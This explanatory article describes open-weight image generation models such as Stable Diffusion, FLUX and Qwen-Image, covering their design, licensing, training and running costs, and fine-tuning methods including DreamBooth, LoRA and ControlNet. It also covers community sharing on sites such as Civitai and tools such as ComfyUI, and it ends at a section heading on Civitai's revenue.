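# Open-weight image generation models: community fine-tuning, market position and the difficulty of earning revenue

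## What an open-weight image model is

An image generation model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. How it does this depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish them, so anyone with a suitable computer can download, run and modify the model. These models are called open-weight. The best-known are Stable Diffusion, first released in 2022, and the FLUX family from Black Forest Labs, a German company. Hobbyists and firms have built a very large number of modified versions and add-on modules for them, but this has often earned the developers little money. That is partly because of what developers give away when they publish a model, and partly because of what the model cost to make.

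### From noise to picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design from which most open-weight image generators descend. It builds on diffusion, an older technique in which researchers mix random noise into real pictures and train a network to predict the noise. Once the network does this well at every level of noise, it can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until a picture appears.

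The method worked but was slow, because the network had to process every pixel at every step. Training the strongest pixel-based models would have taken a single graphics processor (GPU) 150 to 1,000 days. Producing 50,000 pictures took about five days. Rombach and colleagues attributed the waste to detail that people cannot see, which makes up most of the data in a digital image. They therefore split the job between separate networks.

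An autoencoder does the compression, using an encoder that shrinks a picture to a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder that turns a latent back into a picture. In the first Stable Diffusion, the encoder divides each side of the picture by eight, according to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the Munich research group behind the model. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each holds 786,432 numbers. Its latent has 64 by 64 cells with four values each, or 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer. The compression loses some detail, which the card lists among the model's limitations.

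The denoising network does the drawing, and it works only on latents. During training a program picks a random step $t$, mixes the matching amount of noise $\epsilon$ into a latent $z$ to get $z_t$, and adjusts the weights so as to reduce the error

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of the noise, $y$ is the picture's caption, and $\tau(y)$ is that caption in numerical form. The formula is the average squared gap between the real noise and the predicted noise. To make a new picture, the software fills a latent with random noise, then runs the network and removes part of the predicted noise, repeating these two steps, often a few dozen times. Finally, the decoder runs once.

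The text encoder is a separate language network that converts the prompt into lists of numbers, one for each word or piece of a word, which guide the denoising. Cross-attention layers in the denoising network compare each region of the latent with these lists and blend in the ones that match best. When this works, the "red" in "red umbrella" is applied to the umbrella. Stable Diffusion 1 used CLIP, an existing network whose weights stayed fixed during training. The project's README, *Stable Diffusion*, gives 860 million parameters (weights) for the denoising network and 123 million for the text encoder, small enough together to run on a graphics card with 10 gigabytes of memory.

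Newer models keep this design but replace its parts. According to the survey of the field in *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), most leading systems now use a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, as the denoising network. They also train it by flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction from noise towards the picture instead of the noise itself. Text encoders have become much larger. *FLUX.2* (Black Forest Labs, 2025) uses a 24-billion-parameter language and vision model from the French company Mistral as its text encoder, alongside a transformer that has 32 billion parameters in the downloadable version. Developers usually leave the text encoder out of the advertised size, so a "6B" model can need much more memory than its name suggests.

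People who modify a model mostly change the denoising network. Rombach and colleagues pointed out that a developer can train the autoencoder once and reuse it for many models. For example, Zeng's group at Princeton built its model i1 with a text encoder from Google and the autoencoder that Black Forest Labs published with FLUX.2. *ZLAB i1 Diffusers Transformer*, by bghira, converts i1 for a tool used in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of images. The repository contains only the denoising network, a transformer, and the tool downloads the other two parts from their original publishers. LoRA files, the small sets of weight changes that hobbyists trade in large numbers, also mostly change the denoising network.

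### Open-weight, open-source and closed

People can use a closed model only through its owner's app or API, a paid interface that lets other software request pictures. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 is closed, as are the [pro] and [flex] versions of FLUX.2, which customers can use only through Black Forest Labs and its partners. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), published on 3 December, offers the company's newest model through the API and also invites firms to license FLUX weights, fine-tune them and run them on their own machines. A model may therefore be closed to the public even though some paying clients have its weights.

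An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. Its licence may still restrict how people use the model or require them to pay. "Open-source" is a stronger term, which in its looser sense means that the licence allows any use, including commercial use, as the standard software licences Apache 2.0 and MIT do.

The stricter sense comes from the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software. Under version 1.0 of its definition for AI, anyone may use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose without permission. The developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The data can stay private where the law prevents sharing. The initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*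 gives the example of medical records, which a hospital could not publish but could describe closely enough for another hospital to assemble a matching set. Some critics call this too lenient and want all the data released. The initiative replies that such a rule would limit open-source AI to a tiny niche.

FLUX.2 [dev], the 32-billion-parameter version, is open-weight but not open-source in either sense. Anyone who accepts the terms can download it, but its licence is non-commercial, and firms must buy a separate one from Black Forest Labs to use it in business, as VentureBeat reported at the launch. The European Open Source AI Index, an academic database that grades AI models on openness, found no list of training data and no training code (*FLUX*, 2026). Non-commercial licences are not unusual for open-weight models. Alibaba released Qwen-Image-2.1 in September 2026 under a research licence,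 with commercial use requiring separate terms, according to gen-ai.news' *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-Image-2.1* (2026).

FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, a smaller model with 4 billion parameters, is harder to classify. Black Forest Labs calls it open-source, and in the loose sense it is, because it carries the Apache 2.0 licence. The model card lists forbidden uses but states that nothing in the card restricts the licence. The model does not meet the stricter definition, because the card describes how the company filtered its training pictures without naming the datasets, and the public code repository covers running the model but not training it. The 9-billion-parameter [klein] has nearly the same design but a non-commercial licence, so it is not open-source even in the loose sense.

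Princeton's i1, from June 2026, goes furthest. Zeng and colleagues reserve "fully open" for models whose weights, data and code are all public. They trained i1, which has 3 billion parameters, only on datasets that anyone can obtain, and they released its weights, the code for training and running it, and the pipeline that prepares the data. i1 has an MIT licence on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing model files. It appears to clearly meet the strict definition, but the Open Source Initiative does not rule on individual models, and the recipe covers only the denoising network, because the autoencoder and the text encoder came ready-made from two companies. Full openness also still means somewhat lower quality. i1 comes close to much larger open-weight models on automated tests, but Zeng and colleagues say that its pictures look noticeably worse.

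*LLaDA-Image*, a 6-billion-parameter model from September 2026, is an intermediate case. Its weights, training code and detailed recipes were released as "fully open", but the announcement lists no released dataset.

The licence affects revenue more than the missing training data does. A company can sell pictures made with FLUX.2 [klein] 4B without paying Black Forest Labs. It can download FLUX.2 [dev] just as easily, but it needs a paid agreement to use that model for the same purpose. Training data and code matter mainly to the few users who want to rebuild a model from scratch.

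### Paying once to train, paying every time to run

Training is a large one-time expense. CompVis reported using 150,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 data-centre chips to train Stable Diffusion 1. The team ran 256 of them at once, so training took a little over three weeks of continuous running. At four dollars per GPU-hour, that much computing would cost about $600,000.

A recent model cost nearly the same to train. Alibaba's Z-Image Team (2025), in *Z-Image*, reported using 314,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's faster H800 to train a 6-billion-parameter model, and put the cost at $628,000, assuming an H800 rents for about two dollars an hour. Low-resolution training took 147,500 hours, a stage that mixed resolutions and added picture editing took 142,500, and final polishing took 24,000. The team describes this as unusually cheap and says that leading models often need orders of magnitude more. Outsiders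 can rarely check such comparisons. The European index, for example, found no information on the hardware used to train FLUX.2 [dev].

These sums also leave out most of a developer's spending, because they cover only the successful training run and not salaries, data preparation or earlier attempts. In the i1 project, for example, the final training run took about 708 hours, roughly a month, on one cluster of Google's TPU chips. Before that, Zeng's group ran more than 300 experiments to decide how to build the model, using over 700,000 chip-hours. Google's research programme supplied most of the computing, which a company would have had to pay for.

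Running a trained model, called inference, costs money for every picture. *Trait Collapse in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports that an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, takes about 8 seconds to make a picture with SDXL, 12 with FLUX.1 [dev] and 15 with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. A version of Qwen-Image took about 25 seconds on an A100. If the A100 costs two dollars an hour, that picture costs 1.4 cents.

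Developers have lowered this cost mainly by cutting the number of steps. A distilled model is trained to copy a slower model in fewer steps. Z-Image-Turbo needs only 8 and generates a picture in under a second on an H800. At that speed, the 314,000 GPU hours used for training could have produced more than a billion pictures. Training is therefore a fixed cost that becomes small per picture only with very heavy use, while generating each picture costs almost nothing.

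Whoever runs an open-weight model pays for the computing, whereas the owner of a closed model pays for the GPUs and recovers the money in its price. FLUX 3 Image Klein, from October 2026, is available both through a paid API and as downloadable weights. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) gives a starting API price of 0.9 cents a picture and says that the distilled version, with its weights stored at lower precision, makes a one-megapixel picture in under 9 seconds on an RTX 4070, a mid-range gaming card. Someone who already owns the card pays for a few seconds of electricity, and Black Forest Labs receives nothing for the computing.

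### The main open releases

The table gives the month or day where the developer or the press reported one. The date for SDXL is that of its paper, *SDXL* (2023), and the date for FLUX.1 comes from movetheneedle.news' *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026). The years for Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image come from *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (2025), a benchmark paper that tested them.

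| Release | Date | Developer | Denoising network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 2022 | CompVis, with Stability AI | U-Net (an older, convolutional design), 0.86 billion parameters |
| SDXL | July 2023 | Stability AI | U-Net, for pictures of 1024 by 1024 pixels |
| Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 | 2024 | Stability AI | Transformer, 2 billion in SD3 Medium |
| FLUX.1 | August 2024 | Black Forest Labs | Transformer, 12 billion in [dev] |
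| Qwen-Image | 2025 | Alibaba | Transformer, 20 billion |
| FLUX.2 | 25 November 2025 ([dev]); 15 January 2026 ([klein]) | Black Forest Labs | Transformer, 32 billion in [dev], 4 or 9 billion in [klein] |
| Z-Image | November 2025 | Alibaba | Transformer, 6 billion |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | 15 October 2026 | Black Forest Labs | 5.6 billion |

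## How people modify a released model

The most direct way to modify a released model is to continue its training on a new set of pictures. Several other methods began as attempts to do this with less computing power. The methods differ mainly in how many parameters they train, which affects the size of the resulting file, the hardware needed and how much of the base model's general ability remains.

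### Full fine-tuning and DreamBooth

Full fine-tuning repeats the developer's training procedure on new pictures and adjusts every weight. It produces a checkpoint, a complete set of weights as large as the original. A FLUX 3 Image Klein checkpoint takes up 11.2 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, according to Black Forest Labs.

Training a model takes far more memory than storing it, because the program also keeps a correction for each weight and some history of earlier corrections. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026), a survey mainly about language models, gives a rule of thumb of about 16 gigabytes of GPU memory per billion weights. By that rule, a network of 5.6 billion weights needs about 90 gigabytes, and an RTX 4090 has 24. Black Forest Labs' training guide for FLUX.2 [klein] recommends high-end hardware for full fine-tuning and estimates that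 it takes days to weeks. The company rates full fine-tuning highest for flexibility and quality, and suggests it for specialised subjects and commercial products.

If someone trains every weight on only a few photographs of one dog, the network may start to draw that dog whenever a prompt mentions a dog, and it may keep repeating the poses in the photographs. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to limit both effects.

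The user supplies three to five pictures and captions each one "a [V] dog", where [V] stands for a rare string of characters that means almost nothing to the model. Ordinary words such as "special" work less well, because training first has to detach them from their old meanings. The unmodified model then makes about 1,000 pictures of its own from the prompt "a dog". In terms of predicted noise, training reduces two errors together:

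$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \epsilon' - \epsilon_\theta(z'_{t'}, t', c') \rVert^2\right]$$

The first term uses the user's photographs $z$ and their caption $c$ to teach the network the new dog. The second uses images of dogs $z'$ that the model generated, with the plain caption $c'$, to keep the word "dog" tied to dogs in general. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. Ruiz and colleagues found about 1,000 training steps enough, which took five minutes on an A100 with Stable Diffusion.

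### Textual inversion

*An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced textual inversion, which adds a new word to a model's vocabulary without changing any existing weights. A text encoder first looks up each word, or piece of a word, in a table that assigns it a list of numbers. Textual inversion adds an entry for an invented word and adjusts only that entry until prompts such as "a photo of [invented word]" reproduce three to five example pictures. In the paper, this took 5,000 steps on two V100s, an older type of data-centre GPU. In Stable Diffusion 1 an entry has 768 numbers, so the file is only a few kilobytes. The user can put the new word into any prompt, for example to ask for an oil painting of the pictured object.

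Textual inversion only finds a description for something the network can already draw, so it cannot teach the network to draw anything new. Ruiz and colleagues compared it with DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion. When people judged which pictures looked more like the subject, 68% of answers favoured DreamBooth and 22% textual inversion, with the rest undecided. When they judged which pictures followed the prompt better, 81% favoured DreamBooth and 12% textual inversion. DreamBooth also scored higher on an automated measure of likeness, with 0.67 against 0.57 for textual inversion. Real photographs of the same subject scored 0.77.

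DreamBooth produced better likenesses but much larger files. Ruiz and colleagues got their best results by training every layer, so each new subject, such as a dog or handbag, required its own checkpoint of several gigabytes.

### LoRA

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) achieves much of the effect of full fine-tuning with a small file. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the method for language models. Simo Ryu adapted it to Stable Diffusion in 2022, according to *Navigating Text-to-Image Customization* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024).

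Most of a network's weights sit in matrices, tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. LoRA leaves each matrix $W$, with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, as it is. Training produces a correction made from two much thinner matrices:

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

The matrix $B$ has size $m \times r$ and $A$ has size $r \times n$. The rank $r$ is small, often between 4 and 32, and the number $s$ sets the strength of the change. $BA$ has the same shape as $W$, so a program can add $sBA$ to $W$. The file needs to hold only $B$ and $A$, which together have $r(m+n)$ numbers.

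Stable Diffusion 1 contains matrices of 1280 by 1280. Full fine-tuning changes all 1,638,400 numbers in such a matrix. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ each have 1280 × 16 = 20,480 numbers, for a total of 40,960, or 2.5% of the full matrix. At two bytes per number, they take up 82 kilobytes. A LoRA that changed 300 such matrices would come to about 25 megabytes.

The saving comes from limiting the correction to 16 features of the layer's input. $A$ condenses 1,280 incoming numbers to 16, and $B$ spreads those 16 over 1,280 outputs. Sixteen features are often enough for a new style or character, because the base model can already render light, anatomy and perspective. Training usually starts with $B$ set to zero, which makes $BA$ zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the base model.

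Users can change the strength $s$ after training. Zero gives the base model, and one gives the full effect of the LoRA. Values in between weaken the effect, and values above one exaggerate it, often distorting the pictures. For example, the recommended strength for noema-art's LoRA *valkyriesorder3flux-klein* is 0.8 to 1.0. Training software also applies a separate fixed scaling, usually a setting called alpha divided by the rank. Once the user has chosen a strength, a program can permanently add $s\,BA$ to $W$, and the modified model then runs as fast as the original.

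Black Forest Labs says a typical LoRA for FLUX.2 [klein] is 10 to 200 megabytes and takes one to three hours to train on consumer GPUs. Batifol (2026), in *Fine-tune FLUX.2 [klein] with a LoRA under 60 minutes*, says training the 4-billion-parameter model takes about an hour on an RTX 4090 and costs roughly 50 cents if the user rents the card. Amazon Web Services advises 20 to 50 good pictures for most subjects. ms2stationthis, in *dutchbaroqueflux-klein*, used 21 captioned pictures to teach the same model a Dutch Baroque painting style, at rank 32 and over 4,000 steps.

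Training error is a poor guide to when to stop, because it keeps falling after the pictures have begun to get worse. stephenbtl, in *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B*, a starter page for the same model, tells beginners to watch sample pictures. The samples usually look best around step 750 to 1,500 of a run of about 1,800.

### How the training methods compare

Yeh and colleagues compared several of these methods in a paper at ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. They had built LyCORIS, a free library of fine-tuning methods that extend LoRA. One of them, LoHa, multiplies two low-rank corrections together, number by number. With as many trained values as a rank-16 LoRA, LoHa can produce a correction of rank up to 64. LoKr builds a large correction by repeating a small block of numbers at different scales.

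Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,706 pictures of anime characters, film characters, scenes, stuffed toys and styles. They tested LoRA, LoHa, LoKr and full fine-tuning in 26 configurations, changing one setting at a time. They repeated each run with three random starting points and saved the model at three stages, which gave 234 versions. They generated 14,900 pictures with each version, about 3.5 million in total, and scored them automatically for likeness to the training pictures, match with the prompt, and variety.

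*Navigating Text-to-Image Customization* tentatively ranks the methods overall from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Full fine-tuning appears twice because its results depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights.

| | LoRA | LoHa | LoKr | Full fine-tuning, higher learning rate | Full fine-tuning, lower learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
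| Match with prompt | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Variety | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

No method scored best on every measure. The methods that reproduced the subject most closely tended to produce less varied pictures, and LoKr also followed new prompts worst. More training generally improved likeness and worsened the other scores. Changing the learning rate alone moved full fine-tuning from first to last on likeness, a bigger change than switching between LoRA, LoHa and LoKr. A hobbyist who gets a poor result from LoRA may therefore gain more by changing the settings than by changing the method.

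When Yeh and colleagues trained only the attention layers, likeness fell sharply but the other scores improved. In one example the model failed to learn a character's uniform. The researchers warn that exceptions to all these patterns are common. They also had no usable measure of picture quality, because the three automated ones they tried did not suit generated images. The base model dates from 2022 and has an older type of network, so the exact ranking may not hold for FLUX or Qwen-Image. The tension between likeness and flexibility probably applies to them too, since DreamBooth's second error term was meant to manage the same problem.

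### ControlNet

A style LoRA changes how a picture looks but gives the user little control over where things go in it. The exact angle of an elbow is hard to describe in words, and the model may not follow the description. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced ControlNet, which addresses this by adding a second input. The user supplies a stick-figure pose, a line drawing or a depth map (an image that records how far away each point is), and the model generates a picture that matches it.

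Zhang and colleagues locked all the weights of Stable Diffusion and made a second copy of 13 of its 25 blocks, the part of the network that takes in the noisy latent. Only the copy changes in training. It receives the same input as the original plus the pose or drawing, which a small extra network has converted to the size of the latent. The original and the copy are joined by simple layers whose weights all start at zero. If $\mathcal{F}$ is a block with locked weights $\Theta$, $\Theta_c$ the weights of the copy, $x$ the input, $c$ the control picture in numerical form and $\mathcal{Z}_1$, $\mathcal{Z}_2$ the joining layers, the output is

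$$y_c = \mathcal{F}(x; \Theta) + \mathcal{Z}_2\big(\mathcal{F}(x + \mathcal{Z}_1(c); \Theta_c)\big)$$

At the start of training, $\mathcal{Z}_2$ multiplies its input by zero, so the second term is zero and $y_c$ equals the output of the unmodified model. The network therefore already makes good pictures when training begins, and the control takes effect only as the joining weights move away from zero.

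A layer full of zeros can still learn. For an output $wx + b$, the effect of a small change in $w$ is proportional to $x$, which is not zero, so the first training step can change $w$. The copy itself starts to change only after that, because until then nothing it computes reaches the output.

When Zhang and colleagues started the joining layers with random numbers instead of zeros, quality fell to about the level of a much smaller add-on without a copied network. They concluded that random noise had damaged the copy early in training. With zeros, pictures stayed good throughout training, and the model learned to follow the control suddenly, usually within 10,000 steps.

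Training a ControlNet takes much less computing than training a base model. Keeping a locked original beside the copy added about 23% to the memory needed for training and 34% to the time per step. Stability AI had trained a depth-controlled version of Stable Diffusion 2 on more than 12 million pictures, using thousands of GPU-hours. Zhang and colleagues trained a ControlNet for the same task on 200,000 pictures in five days, using one gaming graphics card. Twelve people studied examples from both models and then tried to tell their pictures apart. They were right 52% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. The group was small, but even a rough tie is impressive with about a sixtieth as many pictures.

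The drawback of a ControlNet is that its file is large, because it contains a copy of much of the network. ComfyUI Wiki, which tracks add-ons for ComfyUI, a popular program for running image models, lists a 7.5-gigabyte ControlNet from Alibaba for Qwen-Image 2.1. It combines eight kinds of control with inpainting, the redrawing of a marked area. Researchers still use the original design. *Text2Thermal* (2026), for example, attaches a ControlNet to a locked image model to control the layout of synthetic thermal images.

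### Combining LoRAs and merging checkpoints

Because a LoRA is a correction that a program adds to the weights, a user can load several at once:

$$W' = W + s_1 B_1 A_1 + s_2 B_2 A_2$$

Someone might combine one LoRA for a character with another for a watercolour style, each with its own strength. Their weight changes can always be added together, but the images can still go wrong because each LoRA was trained alone on an otherwise unmodified base model. When both are active, they change the same matrices, and each layer receives input that the other LoRA has already altered. Their combined effect on a feature may be too strong if both strengthen it, while opposing changes weaken each other. Lowering both strengths reduces the damage, but also the effect the user wanted.

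*AutoLoRA* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much combining LoRAs harms image quality. The tests used two or three LoRAs chosen at random from 162 popular ones for FLUX.1 [dev], with prompts generated from the sample pictures published with them. Software that predicts which pictures people will prefer gave FLUX.1 an average score of 18.28 with no LoRA and 17.19 with two added directly. In a separate test with three LoRAs, the score fell from 18.35 to 16.78. The pictures also matched their prompts less closely in both tests.

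People rarely combine LoRAs at random, however. Li, Duan and colleagues also tested pairs of one object and one style, which is closer to normal use. Direct addition scored 0.728 for likeness to the object and 0.579 for likeness to the style, while their far more elaborate method scored 0.742 and 0.577. On these figures the improvement is slight, though they describe it as significant.

Their method trains a small filter in each layer, which controls how much of each LoRA is applied at each point in the denoising. With random combinations, it scored much higher than adding the LoRAs together, and slightly higher than the base model alone with both two and three LoRAs. They also built a search tool that picks suitable LoRAs for a prompt from their weights, since many LoRAs come with little description. With three retrieved LoRAs, the preference score rose from 17.29 to 17.64 on prompts based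 on the LoRAs' own sample pictures, and from 17.89 to 18.10 on prompts from a public collection. These gains are only 1 to 2% on an automated score, so it is unclear how many users would notice them.

Training the modules together is another way to avoid conflicts. In *Spanning the Visual Analogy Space with a Weight Basis of LoRAs*, Manor, Gal and colleagues (2026) trained 32 small LoRAs along with a network that chooses a mixture of them for each request. The user shows the system a picture before and after an edit, and it applies the same edit to another picture. Mixing added about one second to a generation time of 32 seconds. This method cannot prevent conflicts between the LoRAs that people have already published, because those were trained separately.

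Merging checkpoints is the same addition applied to whole models. Suppose two people fully fine-tune the same base model $W$, so that one has $W + D_A$ and the other $W + D_B$. A weighted average of their checkpoints is

$$(1-\lambda)(W + D_A) + \lambda(W + D_B) = W + (1-\lambda)D_A + \lambda D_B$$

Merging two checkpoints fine-tuned from the same base model preserves the base model and keeps each person's changes at reduced strength. It costs almost nothing because it requires no training, only a program that reads two files and writes a third of the same size. People can also subtract the base model from a checkpoint and add the difference to another one. Yeh and colleagues designed LyCORIS so that users can scale a saved difference and apply it to a different base model.

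Merged checkpoints can suffer from the same conflicts as stacked LoRAs, and more complex merging methods do not always help. Li, Duan and colleagues tested DARE, which drops a random part of each correction before combining them. It did worse than plain addition, scoring 16.41 with two LoRAs and 14.88 with three.

### Distillation, and why developers publish a slow version

Distillation can save more computing than the lower number of steps suggests. An ordinary model might need 50 steps to make a picture, and at each step the software usually runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once without. It then exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely, a technique called classifier-free guidance. That makes 100 runs in total. The distilled copy learns to do the work of several steps in one. It can also learn to produce the guided result directly, so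 that each step needs only one run.

The distilled FLUX 3 Image Klein takes 16 steps, compared with 50 for the undistilled base. On its GB300 data-centre hardware, Nvidia measured 0.55 seconds per image for the distilled model and 1.7 for the base. Others can also distil a model if they have its weights, and the result can be a LoRA. ComfyUI Wiki lists a 346-megabyte LoRA from Alibaba that cuts Qwen-Image 2.1 to four steps, and LoRAs from PrunaAI and Viggle that work with five steps and no guidance.

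However, distilled models are bad starting points for fine-tuning. KigML's *flux2 klein 4b training adapter* comes with a warning that training directly on such a model breaks down the distillation very quickly. Ordinary training teaches the network to predict the noise at each point, as a slow model does, and this overwrites the large jumps that a distilled network has learned to take. The user gets a new style but loses the speed.

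KigML's workaround is an adapter, itself a LoRA, that turns the fast, distilled model back into something like the slow one. The user loads the adapter while training a new LoRA, so that the new one does not have to undo the distillation itself, and removes the adapter afterwards.

Developers can avoid the problem by publishing both versions, and Black Forest Labs now does. It released FLUX 3 Image Klein as a base model for fine-tuning and a distilled one for quick generation. AI Toolkit, a widely used training program, supported training LoRAs on the base model from the first day. FLUX.2 [klein] 4B also comes in both forms, and its distilled version needs only four steps.

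A LoRA trained on the slow base model will usually load on the fast distilled one, because the two have the same structure and closely related weights. The Dutch Baroque LoRA and noema-art's were both trained on the base. However, their instructions recommend 25 steps on the distilled model, which gives up most of its speed advantage, so they are not evidence that a LoRA trained on the base works equally well at four steps.

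### Why a module fits only its own base model

A LoRA is a set of corrections to particular weights and makes sense only with those weights. If the new model has matrices of a different size, the program cannot add the corrections. If the sizes match, the result may still be nonsense, because training starts from random numbers, and the 300th value in a layer might respond to hair in one model and to brickwork in another. Textual inversion has the same limitation, since its list of numbers has meaning only for the text encoder it was trained with.

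An add-on trained on a base model can also work on fine-tuned versions of it. Fine-tuning keeps the model's structure and usually changes its weights only a little, so most of the internal features keep their meaning. Zhang and colleagues found that ControlNets trained on Stable Diffusion worked without further training on Comic Diffusion and Protogen 3.4, two hobbyist variants of that model. But noema-art's LoRA for FLUX.1 [dev] needed another 4,000 training steps to work with FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, although both models come from the same company.

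A new base model therefore starts without most of the modules that people made for the old one, even if it draws much better. Retraining a LoRA is cheap, as in Batifol's 50-cent example, but it requires the original pictures, and Li, Duan and colleagues found that people who share LoRAs often do not publish their training pictures. The Dutch Baroque LoRA is an exception. Its page includes all 21 pictures, their captions and the training settings, so anyone can repeat the work for another model. Without such material, a module is remade only if its maker is willing to do the work again. A ControlNet is harder to replace because it needs many more pictures and longer training.

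### What closed services offer without the weights

Customers of a closed model cannot change its weights, but many of the jobs that LoRAs and ControlNets used to do no longer require it. FLUX 3.1 Image, which Black Forest Labs offers through its API, accepts several reference pictures along with the prompt, so a user can show the model a product or character instead of training it to draw one. A user can also brush over part of a picture and describe the change, draw a box to show where an object should go, or give the exact code for a colour. At one megapixel, a picture costs 1.5 cents in the faster mode and 3 cents in the higher-quality mode, including any reference pictures. ComfyUI Wiki also lists editing models from ByteDance and Tencent that are available only through an API.

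Ruiz and colleagues designed DreamBooth to put a particular dog or bag into new scenes. Users can now do much of this with a few reference pictures in a few seconds, instead of collecting 20 to 50 pictures and training for an hour. For a shop that wants a handbag on ten different backgrounds, training a LoRA is probably no longer worth the trouble. The description of how faithfully the model follows its references comes from its seller, Black Forest Labs, but the saving in effort is obvious. Open-weight models have these features too, and FLUX 3 Image Klein takes up to ten reference pictures, so people who have the weights also have less need for small LoRAs of single subjects.

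People still modify models for other reasons. A reference picture helps only if the model can draw what it shows, and current models get some edits wrong. Manor and colleagues collected 18 LoRAs from Hugging Face that people had trained for FLUX.1 Kontext, an editing model, to make edits it had failed at. Ten reference pictures also cannot convey a style that takes hundreds of examples to define. A box can show where a person should stand but not how each arm should bend, so people still make modules for precise control, even when the base model can edit pictures from instructions. One for Qwen-Image 2.1, Fisher Pose, combines a LoRA with a 3D mannequin and 209 skeleton poses.

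People also need the weights to repair a model. ComfyUI Wiki lists a community LoRA that corrects washed-out colours and broken fine texture in Qwen-Image 2.1, and a retrained decoder that removes a checkerboard pattern from its pictures. Another project, Zen Image Edit, replaced the model's 17.5-gigabyte text encoder with one of 1.7 gigabytes so that the model would run on smaller machines. Customers of a closed model have to wait for its owner to make such changes. They also have to send their pictures to someone else's servers, which may rule out the service for a hospital or for a film studio with an unreleased design.

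Hosted fine-tuning lies between the two. Black Forest Labs lets customers upload a LoRA for FLUX.2 [klein] and generate pictures with the modified model through its API, so they don't need their own GPU to run it. Civitai, a site where people share models, also offers training as a paid service. Its customers can make an editing LoRA from pairs of pictures showing the input and the desired result. A company can get its house style in every picture without handling the weights, as long as the provider offers training for the model it wants. Firms that want to rebuild the text encoder, distil their own faster version or run the model privately have to license the weights, and Black Forest Labs' engineers then help them with the fine-tuning.

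## Where variants are shared and which ones people use

To use someone else's LoRA, people have to find it, learn which base model it fits, and load the two together in a program. A few websites help people find LoRAs, and many hobbyists use ComfyUI to load them with the base model. Researchers also get nearly all their evidence about which variants people use from these websites.

### The sites and the software

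Civitai, launched in late 2022, is the biggest site devoted to image models. Wei and Zhu (2024) reported 10 million unique visitors a month in November 2023, and their data, which run to mid-December 2023, include 87,042 models. Wagner and Cetinic (2025) counted 231,252 in January 2025, more than two and a half times as many about thirteen months later. Of these, 9,948 were checkpoints and the other 221,304 were add-ons, or about 22 add-ons for every checkpoint. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) reports that 97% of Civitai's add-ons are LoRAs.

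Each LoRA on Civitai has a page with sample pictures, a recommended strength and usually a trigger word, which the user puts in the prompt to get the new style or character. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) reports that many trigger words are not English words, which fits the advice in DreamBooth to use strings that have no prior meaning to the model. According to *Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), people choose LoRAs by their pictures, titles, ratings and download counts because they have no practical way to inspect the files themselves. The most popular LoRAs have hundreds of thousands of downloads, and a few have millions.

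Hugging Face is a more general site, where developers also publish base models and language models. LibLib is a Chinese counterpart to Civitai. TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai* calls Tensor.Art's features virtually identical to Civitai's. Tensor.Art has a library of checkpoints and LoRAs, a gallery of pictures with their prompts, and a built-in generator that requires a subscription beyond a free limit. SeaArt is similar, but it does not let users download every model.

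CivArchive lists models that Civitai has removed and links to copies elsewhere, without storing any model files. It identifies each file by its hash, a short code computed from the contents, so users can check that a copy from another site is the original. A maker or a site can rarely withdraw a popular variant from circulation once people have downloaded it.

ComfyUI has more contributors than any other free program for running these files. The Linux Foundation's *Generative Art Engines* lists 11,046 contributors from 637 organisations, about three times as many contributors as for InvokeAI, a rival program. ComfyUI shows the steps for making an image as boxes joined by lines. One box loads the base model, another adds a LoRA at a chosen strength, and others encode the prompt, remove the noise and decode the result. To combine two LoRAs, the user inserts a second LoRA box after the first.

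ComfyUI writes the whole workflow diagram into each PNG picture it saves, so anyone who opens the file in the program gets the same settings. People can therefore share a method by posting a picture. Marshall, in *API Keys Leaking in PNG Metadata of AI Images*, found 159,752 such pictures on ten public Discord servers. Of these, 681 contained working API keys, which suggests that many users do not know what they are sharing.

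ComfyUI makes it easier to try a new base model, because the user keeps the same program and changes only the files. According to ComfyUI Wiki, version 0.37.0 supports Qwen-Image 2.1 directly and comes with three ready-made workflow diagrams for it. LoRAs make switching harder, because the user can't carry the old ones over to the new model.

### How Civitai makes money

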